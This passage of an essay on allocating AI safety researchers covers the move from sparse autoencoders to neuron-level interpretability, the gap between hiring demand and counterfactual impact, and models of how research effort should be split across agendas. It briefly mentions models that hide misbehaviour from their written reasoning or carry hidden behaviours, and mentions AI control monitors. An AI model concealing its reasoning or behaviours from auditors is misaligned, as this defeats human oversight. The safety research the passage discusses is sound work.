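Goodfire also moved away from SAEs and towards studying the geometry of a model's activity, as its researchers explained on The Cognitive Revolution's *Don’t Fight Backprop* (2026). For example, a vision model may represent a rabbit across several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly tried to break models into parts and explain how the parts interact. Over the past year it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Lindsey wrote that the team changed because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and because the company had real incidents to investigate.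 Both reasons would apply however many people had worked on the old agenda.

### The return to neurons

Meanwhile, some researchers went back to studying the neurons that SAE features had replaced. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do.

In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its original evidence for superposition. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job if their positive and negative activity are counted separately. Cammarata acknowledged that the figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity the researcher ignores.

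In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI tools, Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Since the neurons are the same, the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. Nanda suspects that the standard explains part of the increase. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reported Nanda's view that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and doesn't greatly change the outlook for interpretability.

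Two studies in November relied less on judgments about what counts as a single meaning. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one part of a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of each neuron, an AI judge could also predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, in a test against random text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

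Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Similar baselines outperformed SAEs in 2025. However, neurons take less work to use, because nobody has to train a second network or label any data.

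### Whether the easy problems came back

Better tools seem to have uncovered a lot of easy work. The image model with the V-shape neuron also has more than a hundred neurons that detect poses shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Cammarata believes nobody had noticed them before, even though researchers had studied the model for years. Researchers had largely stopped looking at neurons because they thought neurons were hopelessly mixed.

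*I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes Cammarata's comparison of interpretability to a crossword, where each answer makes the others easier. In the knowledge production function, this would mean a positive φ. According to the review, the work is important but will not solve interpretability soon.

The new easy work doesn't necessarily make room for many more people. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write and test their neuron descriptions, so a newcomer labelling neurons by hand might add almost nothing. Describing neurons also doesn't make a model safe. Nanda pointed out that a neuron with a harmless description could still contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires with others. The next researcher would probably add more by building on another of Shone and Dunlap's results, that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in a model after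 further training.

### Signs that a team lead can check

An agenda may be crowded when variations on its method all perform about equally well. By early 2025, researchers had designed several kinds of SAE, including TopK, Gated, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Smith and colleagues compared several ways to prepare SAEs for chat, such as training them from scratch and adapting existing ones, and found little systematic difference, so another variant would probably not have helped much.

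Similar results are more useful when they come from different tasks. The failures of SAEs at detection, steering and removing knowledge were more convincing together than any of them alone. A small variation on a method can also fix a real fault, as Smith and colleagues thought Matryoshka SAEs had begun to do.

Gains that disappear against a simple baseline are a stronger warning. A lead can easily check for this before hiring someone to improve a method by asking for the best example of the method beating a well-built simple baseline on a task that people outside the agenda care about. For SAEs, there were few good examples. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* noted that SAEs had been the field's hot topic for a year and a half, yet few studies had rigorously compared them with standard baselines.

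Most studies had instead measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt the model's activity, or how well the model still predicted text when it used the rebuilt version. Researchers can keep improving these scores without getting closer to catching a deceptive model. A research lead could take an agenda's last 20 results and count how many address a safety problem directly. A low count is normal in the first few months, when the tool barely works, but worrying after two years.

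The J-lens, a newer Anthropic tool that reads out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers, is still at an early stage. Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes a variant, the J++ lens, that reveals intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original or another variant, the R-lens. Two improvements to a new tool are no cause for concern. If researchers are still producing variants in 2028 that score better on the same tests but have no new uses, the lead should look for other work to fund.

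### Why paper counts mislead

A count of papers would miss most of this. It would include *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* as another SAE paper, although that paper is a reason to do less SAE work. It would leave out the results that helped change DeepMind's direction, which the team published as informal notes that it did not consider suitable for a paper. It would also leave out the neuron studies that Goodfire and Anthropic published on their own websites.

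AI has also made papers easier to produce. In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the cap a stopgap response to AI and reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. The number of papers on an agenda could therefore have doubled in that time without anyone joining it.

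The cap can distort counts in the other direction. A researcher who used to submit four short papers a month might now combine them into two, so an agenda could appear to shrink while the same people did the same work. Times Higher Education reported that total submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, so an analyst can't correct for the cap by assuming that every field shrank.

### Too many people or a flawed method

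The evidence suggests that the disappointing results from SAEs came from a flawed method more than from crowding. If crowding had been the cause, we would expect a small group to have got useful results and a larger one to have got less per person, because they duplicated work and raced each other. But SAEs did worse than linear probes at least partly because they discarded information, and they would have done so even if only five people had worked on them. Depletion of interpretability as a whole is also a poor explanation, given how much researchers found when they returned to neurons. Some of the people designing variants probably duplicated each other's work, but better coordination would mostly have given them slightly better SAEs.

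Having more researchers may have exposed the flaw sooner. Several groups reached similar conclusions at around the same time, and newcomers did some of the testing (MATS lists *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* among its fellows' work). But the number of people who try to find out whether a method works also matters. If each researcher had about a 2% chance per year of running a decisive comparison with a baseline, a hundred researchers would take about six months, on average, to produce the first one, and ten would take about five years. At 20%, ten researchers would also take about six months.

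The negative results on SAEs came about a year and a half after the agenda took off, when dozens of people were working on it. Part of that delay was unavoidable because a fair test needed well-trained SAEs, but the results would probably have come sooner if a higher share of people had been testing the method. In late 2024, another person designing SAE variants might have added very little, but one comparing SAEs with linear probes could have saved colleagues a lot of time. If that comparison had led 50 people to change direction six months earlier, it would have freed 25 person-years.

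The case is therefore a poor basis for estimating λ. An analyst who plotted useful results against headcount would see falling returns, blame crowding and perhaps advise the funder to spread the hires over more years. Following that advice would have kept people on SAEs for longer. DeepMind's team instead changed its methods while continuing to work on interpretability.

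## Why hiring demand is not a measure of impact

In spring 2024, most of the AI safety organisations that MATS interviewed wanted iterators, and much of the interpretability field was working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An iterator who took a job designing SAE variants would have met the employer's need but might still have added very little to research progress. Hiring demand shows what organisations want for their own plans, and a funder who treats it as a measure of impact will tend to send people to work that is already well funded.

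### What a vacancy shows

An organisation that advertises a post can usually pay someone and expects that person to be worth the salary to its own plan. In *Recruiting Lead*, for example, MATS advertises for someone to help it double in size by filling more than 40 full-time posts in a year. We can infer that MATS expects to have work for 40 more people, but not that the field needs twice as much of what MATS does.

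A vacancy leaves out at least four things that affect impact:

- whether the organisation's plan would make AI safer if it worked
- who would take the job if this person didn't
- what this person would do instead
- what organisations that don't exist yet would need

Hiring demand also leaves out needs that an organisation can't afford to fill. yams and colleagues found that technical organisations with fewer than ten FTEs often had no strong demand for amplifiers, partly because they were short of money.

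### Counterfactual impact and replaceability

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if someone takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the standard example, a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had not taken the job, another surgeon probably would have, and most of those patients would have lived anyway. The EA Forum defines replaceability as how much the impact of a role would change if the next most likely candidate had it.

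A person can still have a direct impact in a job after we allow for whoever would otherwise have got it. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, the best candidate may be much better than the second best, and the person who misses out can do something useful elsewhere. 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that this impact is typically close to zero, and in 2015 it apologised for having perhaps put people off good jobs.

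These points fit into one formula:

counterfactual impact = a − p × (r − s) − o

Here a is what the person adds in the job, o is what they would add by doing something else, and p is the chance that someone else would otherwise take the job. That replacement would add r in the job and s elsewhere. If the replacement would do just as much good elsewhere (r = s), being replaceable does not reduce the person's impact.

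When a funder creates a post that wouldn't otherwise exist, p is zero, but the funder has to subtract the value of whatever else the money could have bought.

Training programmes face the same problem when they count their successes. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told podcast host Jacob Haimes that the programme picks the people it can move fastest into leading research, rather than those to whom it would make the most difference. So some of the 80% of alumni who went on to work in AI safety would have done so without MATS. Kidd's reason is that research leads create openings for others, so part of the programme's effect would show up in other people's careers.

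### What organisations told MATS in 2024

For the 2024 study, yams and colleagues held 31 interviews, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts. The interviewees all spoke on condition of anonymity, and yams and colleagues published a combined view instead of individual answers. They left governance organisations out of the analysis because they weren't confident they had enough data.

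| Kind of organisation | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the big AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The answers depended heavily on size. Organisations seemed to develop a strong need for amplifiers as they approached 20 FTEs, so two teams on the same agenda could report quite different needs. The rankings also don't show whether an organisation would gain slightly more or ten times more from its first choice than from its second.

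The ranking for independent research came from funders. They thought they had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals on a few existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. yams and colleagues inferred that these funders would prefer independent researchers to work as iterators.

Surveys of existing organisations also miss the people who might found new ones, as the commenter who compared connectors to chief executives pointed out. Seventy organisations, each built around one connector's idea, might report no demand for connectors. If ten new connectors each founded an organisation that hired five iterators, demand for iterators would rise by 50, but a survey of the original 70 would not have shown a need for those ten founders.

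MATS's choice of interviewees only partly explains the low demand for connectors. Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of good ideas, and one interviewee complained that many "idea guys" don't have very good ideas. An 11th inexperienced connector might well never found anything.

yams had called job openings and grant-makers' preferences a decent guide to gaps in the field, which is reasonable as far as it goes. Anthropic's interpretability team, for instance, made its shortage of managers public in 2024 while it was trying to hire them.

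Grants pay for many of the jobs, so vacancies and grant-makers' preferences aren't independent evidence. Training places can depend on the same opinions. Kidd told Haimes that MATS built its committee for choosing mentors from the experts whom the large funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) would consult. If those experts overrated an agenda, its grants, trainees and vacancies could all grow together, and each would seem to confirm the others. Kidd also said that MATS no longer consults the funder about its choices and deliberately includes some less popular agendas, which should reduce the risk.

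There is no comparable signal for founders. According to Kidd, academia gives researchers a standard path, but it is not at all clear how someone who wants to start a safety project should win funders' confidence.

In a separate online discussion, a critic objected that the report's title confused what employers wanted with what the field needed to solve alignment. A co-author replied that the report described the jobs and funding that existed and made no claim about which ones should exist. MATS later changed the title. On that reading, the study is useful to someone looking for a job in mid-2024 but is weak evidence about which agenda should grow.

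The MATS interviews are also of limited use as a forecast, because the interviewees disagreed about what the field would need later. MATS has not formally checked how well the findings held up, though in its late-2025 update it again found strong demand for iterators and suggested that training people to set agendas might be more valuable.

### How strong demand and many rejections coexist

By 2026 the field had both unfilled jobs and many unsuccessful applicants. That April, a review of about three years of published material on hiring found a good supply of junior technical researchers, too few senior ones to guide them, and a shortage of experienced operations staff. Only 30 to 60 grant-makers worked on AI safety worldwide, and they were too busy to pursue every promising opportunity. Many research fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, and some left places unfilled.

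The review found little on governance and no solid evidence of a founder shortage. It also relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, including MATS, so it mostly reflects employers' views.

Interviews published later in 2026 covered the applicants' side. They included 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people who led organisations or worked on recruitment. The professionals had an average of about 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy, technology and operations. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. For seven of the professionals, continuing to try no longer felt sustainable. Most of the interviewees had come forward after an earlier article on problems with hiring, so people with bad experiences are probably over-represented.

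The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Fifteen years as a lawyer doesn't prepare someone to supervise interpretability research, so the shortage of senior researchers could persist however many lawyers apply. In operations, however, experienced people said they couldn't get hired, even though employers said they wanted experience. Part of that problem may be how organisations hire, since some recruiters admitted that they had trouble judging experience from outside the field.

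80,000 Hours' 2018 article *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* argued that fields are short of specific skills, and rarely of talent in general. The more specific the skills, the harder the post is to fill, so a gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help. A typical application process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, so even an employer three times as keen to hire would accept only 3 to 30%.

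Rejection rates also make the competition look worse than it is, because people apply for more than one job. If 500 people each apply for 20 of the same 100 jobs, each job gets 100 applications on average. Employers then reject 99% of applications, even though one person in five gets a job.

Raising pay is an expensive way to attract more staff. In 80,000 Hours' example, an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises salaries by 10% to attract one more person. It gives everyone the raise to keep pay fair, so the 11th person costs 2.1 times the old salary, with 1.1 going to the new hire and 0.1 to each of the other ten.

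An employer can also value its staff highly without wanting to hire many more. In 80,000 Hours' surveys of effective altruist organisations in 2017 and 2018, the median respondent said they would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. But these employers had already found, trained and come to trust those people. Finding and training someone new would have taken more of their senior staff's time, with a fair chance that the person would turn out to be unsuitable.

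In February 2026, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why strong candidates still struggled to find jobs if the problems were so urgent. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board replied that applicants with strong credentials often lacked the specific skills or field knowledge a job required, and that organisations had limited capacity to manage more people. The poster objected that technology companies that urgently needed staff during the pandemic had hired people who weren't a perfect fit and trained them. The poster also asked why AI safety organisations weren't spending more on managers and training if management was the bottleneck.

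This is a good challenge because an employer's willingness to train people is better evidence than a job advert of how much it wants them. The comparison with technology companies is less convincing, because a company with tens of thousands of employees can absorb a few bad hires more easily than a team of ten, which may lose months of its best researcher's time to one.

A field can be short of people for a kind of work and still reject many who apply to do it. Kidd considers mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety, yet MATS had to turn down about 80% of the 275 people who applied to mentor in one summer programme. Kidd thought at least 100 of those rejected were good enough, and passed their names to other programmes. At MATS, at least, the shortage was of places for mentors.

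### Twenty vacancies against two

Suppose a researcher is choosing between agenda A, which has 20 vacancies, and agenda B, which has two. A unit of progress is equally valuable on both agendas. The figures below are invented and already account for crowding. If the researcher took neither job, they would add 0.2 units of progress a year elsewhere.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | 20 | 2 |
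| The researcher would add (a) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Chance that someone else takes the job otherwise (p) | 90% | 40% |
| The replacement would add in the job (r) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The replacement would add elsewhere (s) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Counterfactual impact | 0.35 | 0.54 |

For agenda A, the calculation is 1.0 − 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.3) − 0.2 = 0.35. Agenda A has ten times the vacancies, and the researcher would be slightly more productive there, but taking the job on B does about 50% more good. This is mainly because A's jobs attract plenty of capable applicants, while B's post would probably stay empty otherwise.

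When a popular agenda hires 20 people at once, a researcher who takes any of the 20 jobs displaces the 21st best candidate. A researcher who is far better than that candidate can therefore have a large impact on the agenda, even if the runner-up for their particular job is nearly as good as they are.

The result depends on B's plan being about as good as A's. If a unit of progress on B were worth a third less, the researcher should choose A. The order would also reverse if B were certain to hire the replacement. The table also leaves out the salary, which the employer could spend on something else if the post stayed empty. If that money would buy 0.3 units of progress, the figures become 0.32 for A and 0.36 for B, a difference too small to favor either one when the inputs are guesses.

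The number of vacancies doesn't appear in the calculation. It matters only indirectly, because 20 open jobs may mean that employers are struggling to fill them, which would lower p. To find out, the researcher would need to know how long the jobs had been open and how many people had turned them down.

### When demand is the better guide

Someone choosing between two jobs on the same agenda doesn't need to know whether that agenda matters more than another, because the answer affects both jobs about equally. The employers' needs are much more informative in this case. If one team has three experimenters who can't work until it hires an engineer, and the other only has money left in its budget, an engineer should usually join the first.

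Demand is also a good guide to impact when a missing skill is holding up other people's work. A team of 20 AI control researchers might spend nine months trying to hire an information security specialist while ten of them each spend one day a week securing their own systems. A specialist who took over that work would free two FTEs of research time, twice what another researcher would add. An outsider who looked only at headcount might consider the team fairly crowded and advise the specialist to go elsewhere.

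The need for information security specialists may well be real. According to the April 2026 review, nearly half the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security skills, while very few programmes trained people in them. The adverts don't show how much of that work protects the public rather than the companies' business, so a specialist should still ask what the job involves.

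### Questions for an employer

80,000 Hours advises candidates to ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. A funder considering a grant for a new post can ask much the same thing. The answer helps to estimate p, and a few more questions cover most of the rest:

- **What happened the last time your first choice turned you down?** A record of what the employer did is more reliable than a guess about what it would do. If it hired the second choice within a month, the next candidate is probably replaceable too.
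- **How did the finalists compare on a work test?** This gives a rough idea of the gap between a and r. One hiring manager in the 2026 interviews routinely saw at least 20 applicants a round who looked ready to advance, but another organisation found that people with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in trials.
- **What will you have finished in a year with this person that you wouldn't have finished without them?** An employer who can name a result, and someone outside the team who would use it, has given better evidence than one who wants help with a backlog.
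- **Who will supervise this person, and what will that supervisor stop doing?** The lost work should come off a.
- **If five equally good people applied, how many would you hire?** An employer who would take only one may have a single important gap to fill. One who would take all five should explain what the fifth would do, which shows how quickly returns fall.
- **Would you rather have this person or a donation worth twice the salary?** An employer who prefers the money may have a more urgent need than the one it advertised.

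Employers want to attract good candidates and win grants, so they have a reason to make every job sound important. They are also poorly placed to judge whether their own plan matters. A candidate or funder can instead ask a researcher on a competing agenda which of the employer's expected results would change that researcher's work. If none would, that is a reason to look more closely at the plan.

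## Choosing between one more person here and a new direction

A team lead with money for one more researcher could add someone to the current agenda or hire someone to start a new direction. A new direction isn't crowded, but it has no tools, supervisors or results yet, and it may lead nowhere. Which is better depends a lot on whether able researchers speed one another up when they work on the same problem.

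### Soares's argument that researchers don't stack

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research groups, argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that a skilled team four times as large won't solve the problem in a quarter of the time. He reasoned that most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them, and those who have one seldom share it with anyone else. The space of possible approaches is so large that each able newcomer tends to start a different line of research, so adding people produces more lines of research without speeding up the existing ones.

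Soares gave a deliberately crude model of this, in which every line of research succeeds, but only after 30 years of study. The first success comes 30 years after the first person started, no matter how many others join. If that person has been working for ten years, a line that someone starts today will succeed ten years after the first, too late to matter.

The argument applies more to some kinds of work than others. Soares thinks many people can study the behaviour of today's models at the same time, while work that needs a new theoretical framework may have to be done one step at a time. For example, a team testing monitors for AI control could probably divide its experiments among its members, but a team trying to work out what it means for a mind to have a goal might not be able to split up the work.

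Newcomers also probably don't usually start new lines of research. Dozens of people joined the work on SAEs, for example. In another forum discussion, a critic of rapid growth complained that the field had gained many research groups but almost no new agendas. One person who replied to Soares suggested that this is because many people have research ideas of their own but believe, probably correctly, that they must fit someone else's idea of safety research to get paid. Soares's claim is more plausible for connectors than for iterators.

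### When completion times vary

In the crude model, every line finishes after exactly 30 years. If 30 years is instead the average, and an unfinished line has the same chance of succeeding each month however long it has been running, the time to success follows an exponential distribution. Each line then has about a 3% chance of succeeding in its first year, and with n independent lines the first success comes after 30/n years on average. That is 7.5 years for four lines and three years for ten.

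Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, made the same assumption about scientists racing to solve a problem with no known method of solution. In their model, the expected time to a solution falls in proportion to the total capacity of everyone who joins. They cite evidence that the timing of patents and papers over a career is consistent with this assumption, but that evidence may not apply to a new theory of alignment, which is a much larger advance than a typical paper.

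The assumption is generous to new lines. It gives one that started on Monday the same chance of succeeding this week as one that has been running for 29 years. If every line needs a minimum of m years, and only the rest of the 30 is random, the first success comes after m + (30 − m)/n years on average:

| Independent lines | No minimum | Minimum of 5 years | Minimum of 20 years | Always 30 years |
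|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 22.5 | 30 |
| 10 | 3 | 7.5 | 21 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 20.1 | 30 |

With a minimum of 20 years, quadrupling the lines saves only a quarter of the time.

Research that builds up in steps falls somewhere in between. Suppose a line of research has three steps, and the time one researcher takes on each step is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten years. Four researchers on separate lines would have their first success after about 14.7 years on average. If all four worked on the same line and shared each step as soon as one of them finished it, they would need only 7.5 years on average. The time saved is a good reason to put people on the same line if the line is sound.

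Sharing doesn't always help when researchers can choose their own problems. Bergstrom and colleagues found that letting scientists publish partial results can delay the full solution, because some may get credit for the easy stages and then move on. This is less of a risk when a team lead assigns the work.

### When most lines fail

Another reply to Soares was that most research directions probably lead nowhere, and nobody knows which until someone tries them, so adding people raises the chance that somebody is on a good one. The person who made this point doubted that Soares disagreed, and Soares did hope that at least one line of research was leading somewhere. Unlike the stacking argument, which was about speed, this reply is about the chance of success.

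If each of n lines of research independently has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An answer in the forum thread *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* proposed making a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, on the guess that 1% would succeed. At that rate, a hundred teams would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand would almost certainly have one. But even a hundred teams would need 400 people, well over half of McAleese's count of technical AI safety researchers.

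Returns from adding lines still diminish, but slowly. The 101st line adds about 37% as much to the chance of success as the first. By comparison, on a single agenda with λ = 0.5, the 101st researcher adds about 5% as much as the first.

This depends on the lines failing for different reasons. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all hundred share a fatal assumption, and each has a 2% chance of success if they don't. Each line still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 63% to 43%, and adding more such lines can't raise it above 50%. Ten variants of the SAE would have been close to a single line, because a flaw in the basic method would have hurt them all.

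Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) made an early case for diversifying research on these grounds. It described MIRI's research as somewhat controversial but useful, because that work relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Between two similarly promising new directions, a funder should prefer the one that could still work if the popular agendas turned out to be mistaken.

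### When a few lines are worth far more than the rest

The value of research directions may also be heavy-tailed, with a few many times as valuable as the typical one. The more directions there are, the better the best one is likely to be. If their values follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the expected value of the best direction grows roughly with the square root of the number of directions, so four times as many would about double it.

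If the values followed a bell curve instead, the gain would be much smaller. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of ten lines would average about 123 and the best of a hundred about 138, an improvement of only 12% for ten times as many lines. Nobody knows which distribution describes AI safety agendas. Someone also has to recognise the best line while it is still small and move people to it, which is harder when researchers are struggling to keep up with what others publish.

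All three replies are weaker if each line of research takes some minimum time. If an answer is needed within ten years and every line takes at least 20, even a thousand lines have no chance of producing it in time. If the minimum is five years and the rest of the 30 years is random, a single line has an 18% chance of succeeding within ten years, and the chance that at least one of ten lines succeeds is 86%. Soares's point is therefore strongest for slow theoretical work that is needed soon, and fairly weak for experimental work that can produce something useful in a few years.

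### The best split between two approaches

Philosophers of science call the problem of spreading researchers across approaches the division of cognitive labour. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. Being rational, they all choose X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure because only model-building could have solved the problem.

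Each approach has a ceiling, which is its chance of success with unlimited effort. In Kitcher's simplest case, n researchers give approach i a chance of success of:

pᵢ × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here pᵢ is the ceiling and k controls how quickly added people bring the approach closer to it. Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra short, that the two approaches can't both succeed. With N researchers in total, the number who should work on the leading approach is:

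n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

If this comes to more than N, everyone should work on the leader.

For an invented example, take 100 researchers, a leading agenda with a ceiling of 60%, an alternative with a ceiling of 30%, and k = 0.05:

| On the leader | On the alternative | Chance the leader succeeds | Chance the alternative succeeds | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% |
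| 72 | 28 | 58.4% | 22.6% | 81.0% |
| 57 | 43 | 56.5% | 26.5% | 83.0% |

The best split of the 100 researchers is 57 on the leading agenda and 43 on the alternative, even though the leading agenda is twice as promising. If all 100 were on the leading agenda, one more person there would raise the chance of success by 0.02 percentage points, while the same person starting the alternative would raise it by 1.5 points, about 74 times as much. But the first 14 researchers to arrive should join the leading agenda, and the 15th should start the alternative.

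Kitcher's model predicts the 72–28 split if researchers care only about winning a prize for the discovery and everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of getting it. When all 100 work on the leading approach, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. Someone who switches alone has a 1.5% chance, so people keep switching until nobody can gain by it. The resulting split is close to the best one, whereas having everyone follow the most promising approach lowers the chance of a discovery by more than 20 percentage points.

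Kitcher also considered approaches that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve very little. Suppose each approach needs 20 people to reach its ceiling, and all 100 researchers work on the leading one. Under Kitcher's formula, one person who left to start the alternative would have only a 0.2% chance of making it work, compared with a 0.6% chance of the prize from staying. Nobody would leave, although moving 20 people could raise the community's chance of success from 60% to 90%. If ten left together, each would have a 1.5% chance of the prize. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors can help because their staff move with them. For the same reason, a funder who wants to start a new direction may do better to pay for a small team than for one person.

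Under the same formula, concentrating researchers on one agenda can be better. With 15 researchers instead of 100, putting everyone on the leading agenda gives a 51% chance of success, while splitting them eight and seven gives 30%.

### Whether credit spreads people out

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that science already has a suitable prize in the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it and almost nothing to the others. He thought the rule was especially good at dividing researchers efficiently among projects when a second success would add little to the first, as with finding the structure of a molecule.

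AI safety is often different, because two ways of detecting deception may catch different cases and both could be worth having. Replication matters too, and Romero's *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages it. In structural biology, Hill and Stein found that races for priority also led to hurried work.

The incentive to earn credit can also fail to spread researchers across programmes. Strevens's *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how one programme can end up with far more researchers than it should have. If scientists are biased towards one kind of programme, the falling chance of credit as more of them join may slow the crowding without reversing it. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that scientists credit whomever they happen to hear about, so well-connected people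 can get credit for discoveries that others also made. That probably weakens the incentive for an unknown researcher to leave a popular agenda.

There is some support for having a few researchers avoid whatever others are doing. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists exploring a landscape where height represented the importance of the results. Scientists who avoided approaches others had taken did far better than those who followed others. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* considers the criticism of this model convincing, although later versions of the model did show a benefit from mixing different kinds of researcher.

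In AI safety, grants and salaries probably affect the choice of agenda more than prizes do. Kitcher imagined a "philosopher-monarch" who assigns scientists to approaches, and a large AI safety funder is closer to that role than anyone is in most sciences. Such a funder could divide researchers among agendas better, but one mistake can send many of them in the same direction. In 2024, the funders MATS interviewed preferred existing directions. The Future of Life Institute's piece mentioned a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check, which would fund some unfashionable ideas without lowering the standard.

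### The case for founders

In November 2025, Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that the field gives too little status to people who start organisations and training programmes. According to Kidd, research roles tend to bring more prestige, higher pay and better access to advisers, so people who could have founded something become researchers instead. Grant-makers have also held back the growth of new organisations, sometimes deliberately.

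Kidd's main argument was that the field was growing too slowly. Applications from would-be mentors at MATS were rising by 50% a year, and those from scholars even faster, but the number of people working in research was rising by only 25%. At that rate the field would grow about sixfold in eight years, short of the 10 to 100 times that Kidd had in mind. A good founder can add more than one extra researcher would, by creating places for many. Kidd admitted that the post had less evidence behind it than it should have, and that co-directing MATS was a conflict of interest.

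Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) makes a similar case. Hobbhahn, who heads the research organisation Apollo, reported that far more of its applicants met a reasonable standard than it could hire, enough to staff a handful of new organisations. *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* presented the groups in a pilot incubator programme held in London in the winter of 2024–25, several of which had already received some funding. Initial funding is a weak test of a new group, because it comes before anyone knows whether the work is useful.

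A new organisation isn't necessarily a new direction. Kidd responded to the objection that the field lacks good ideas by saying that control, interpretability and several other existing agendas could absorb many more people. If so, a founder might do the most good by setting up a second team on one of them. That could relieve a shortage of managers but would do nothing about depletion. In case ideas really are scarce, Kidd separately proposed funding many attempts in the hope of a few large successes, along with contests and programmes for developing new agendas. Only this second response supports new directions, and it depends on heavy-tailed payoffs.

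### The case for concentration

One critic replied under Kidd's post that someone who only wants the field to grow should join a large existing organisation, which can absorb plenty of people. The critic wanted more organisations, but thought founders first needed a good understanding of the problem, ideally shown in published writing. An ordinary start-up learns from its customers whether its product is any good, but a safety organisation can't rely on that feedback, and its customers may steer it towards the wrong work. The critic expected many young founders to end up selling training environments to the big AI companies. Kidd knew of only two start-ups from the safety community that had done something like this, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety.

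Another commenter warned that multiplier effects are hard to get and easy to overestimate, because people tend to slip from the right problem to an easier one that doesn't help. Five researchers hired to work on a poor idea contribute less than one working on a good idea.

These objections support concentrating people on a few directions that experienced researchers can defend. In Kitcher's model, a small workforce also shouldn't split up when each approach needs a critical mass. If the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's count were spread evenly over 60 agendas, each would have about ten. That may be enough for a theoretical project but too few for one that has to build its own tools.

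Concentrating researchers on the leading agenda works badly, however, when that agenda is nearly saturated or its basic method is flawed. In the invented example, the 101st person would have added almost nothing to the leading agenda, even though it was the better one. So people who favour concentration need some evidence that adding researchers would still produce progress, as well as reasons to think the agenda is promising.

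### What a new direction costs

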